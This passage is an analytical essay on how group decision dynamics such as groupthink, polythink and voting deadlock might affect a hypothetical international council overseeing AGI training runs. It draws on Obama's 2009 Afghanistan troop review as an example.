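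One of Mintz and Wayne's examples is President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. The generals wanted about 40,000 more troops, and Vice President Biden wanted a smaller mission aimed at al-Qaeda. After months of argument, Obama sent 30,000 and announced that they would start to leave in July 2011. Mintz and Wayne see this as a compromise that suited neither strategy, though another reader might think Obama listened to both sides and chose something in between. The pair's cases, like Janis's, are weaker because they were judged in hindsight.

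Mintz and Wayne place groupthink and polythink at opposite ends of a scale, with a healthy mixture of agreement and disagreement in the middle. But groups at both ends consider too few options and fail to reconsider those they rejected; a divided group may be unwilling to reopen a bargain. An outsider who saw an AGI council ignore an alternative therefore could not tell which problem it had. Adding another sincere dissenter would help a council that agreed too easily but could paralyse one that was already split.

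Much would depend on what happens when the council is deadlocked. Suppose ten member states have one vote each and important decisions need seven votes. If the project needs a vote to start the next training run, four governments can stop it, but if training continues unless the council votes to halt it, four governments can keep it going, however worried the other six are. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints require a vote to proceed, so a deadlock would pause training.

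A pause caused by deadlock has its own dangers. A government that wanted faster progress might leave and build its own system, and MAGIC's ban on other developers would last only as long as its members enforced it. To keep that government in the project, the other members might offer a compromise, such as a smaller training run with extra monitoring. That could be a sensible precaution, or the council could be accepting a risk that most of its members had thought too great, because nobody wanted to be blamed for breaking up the project.
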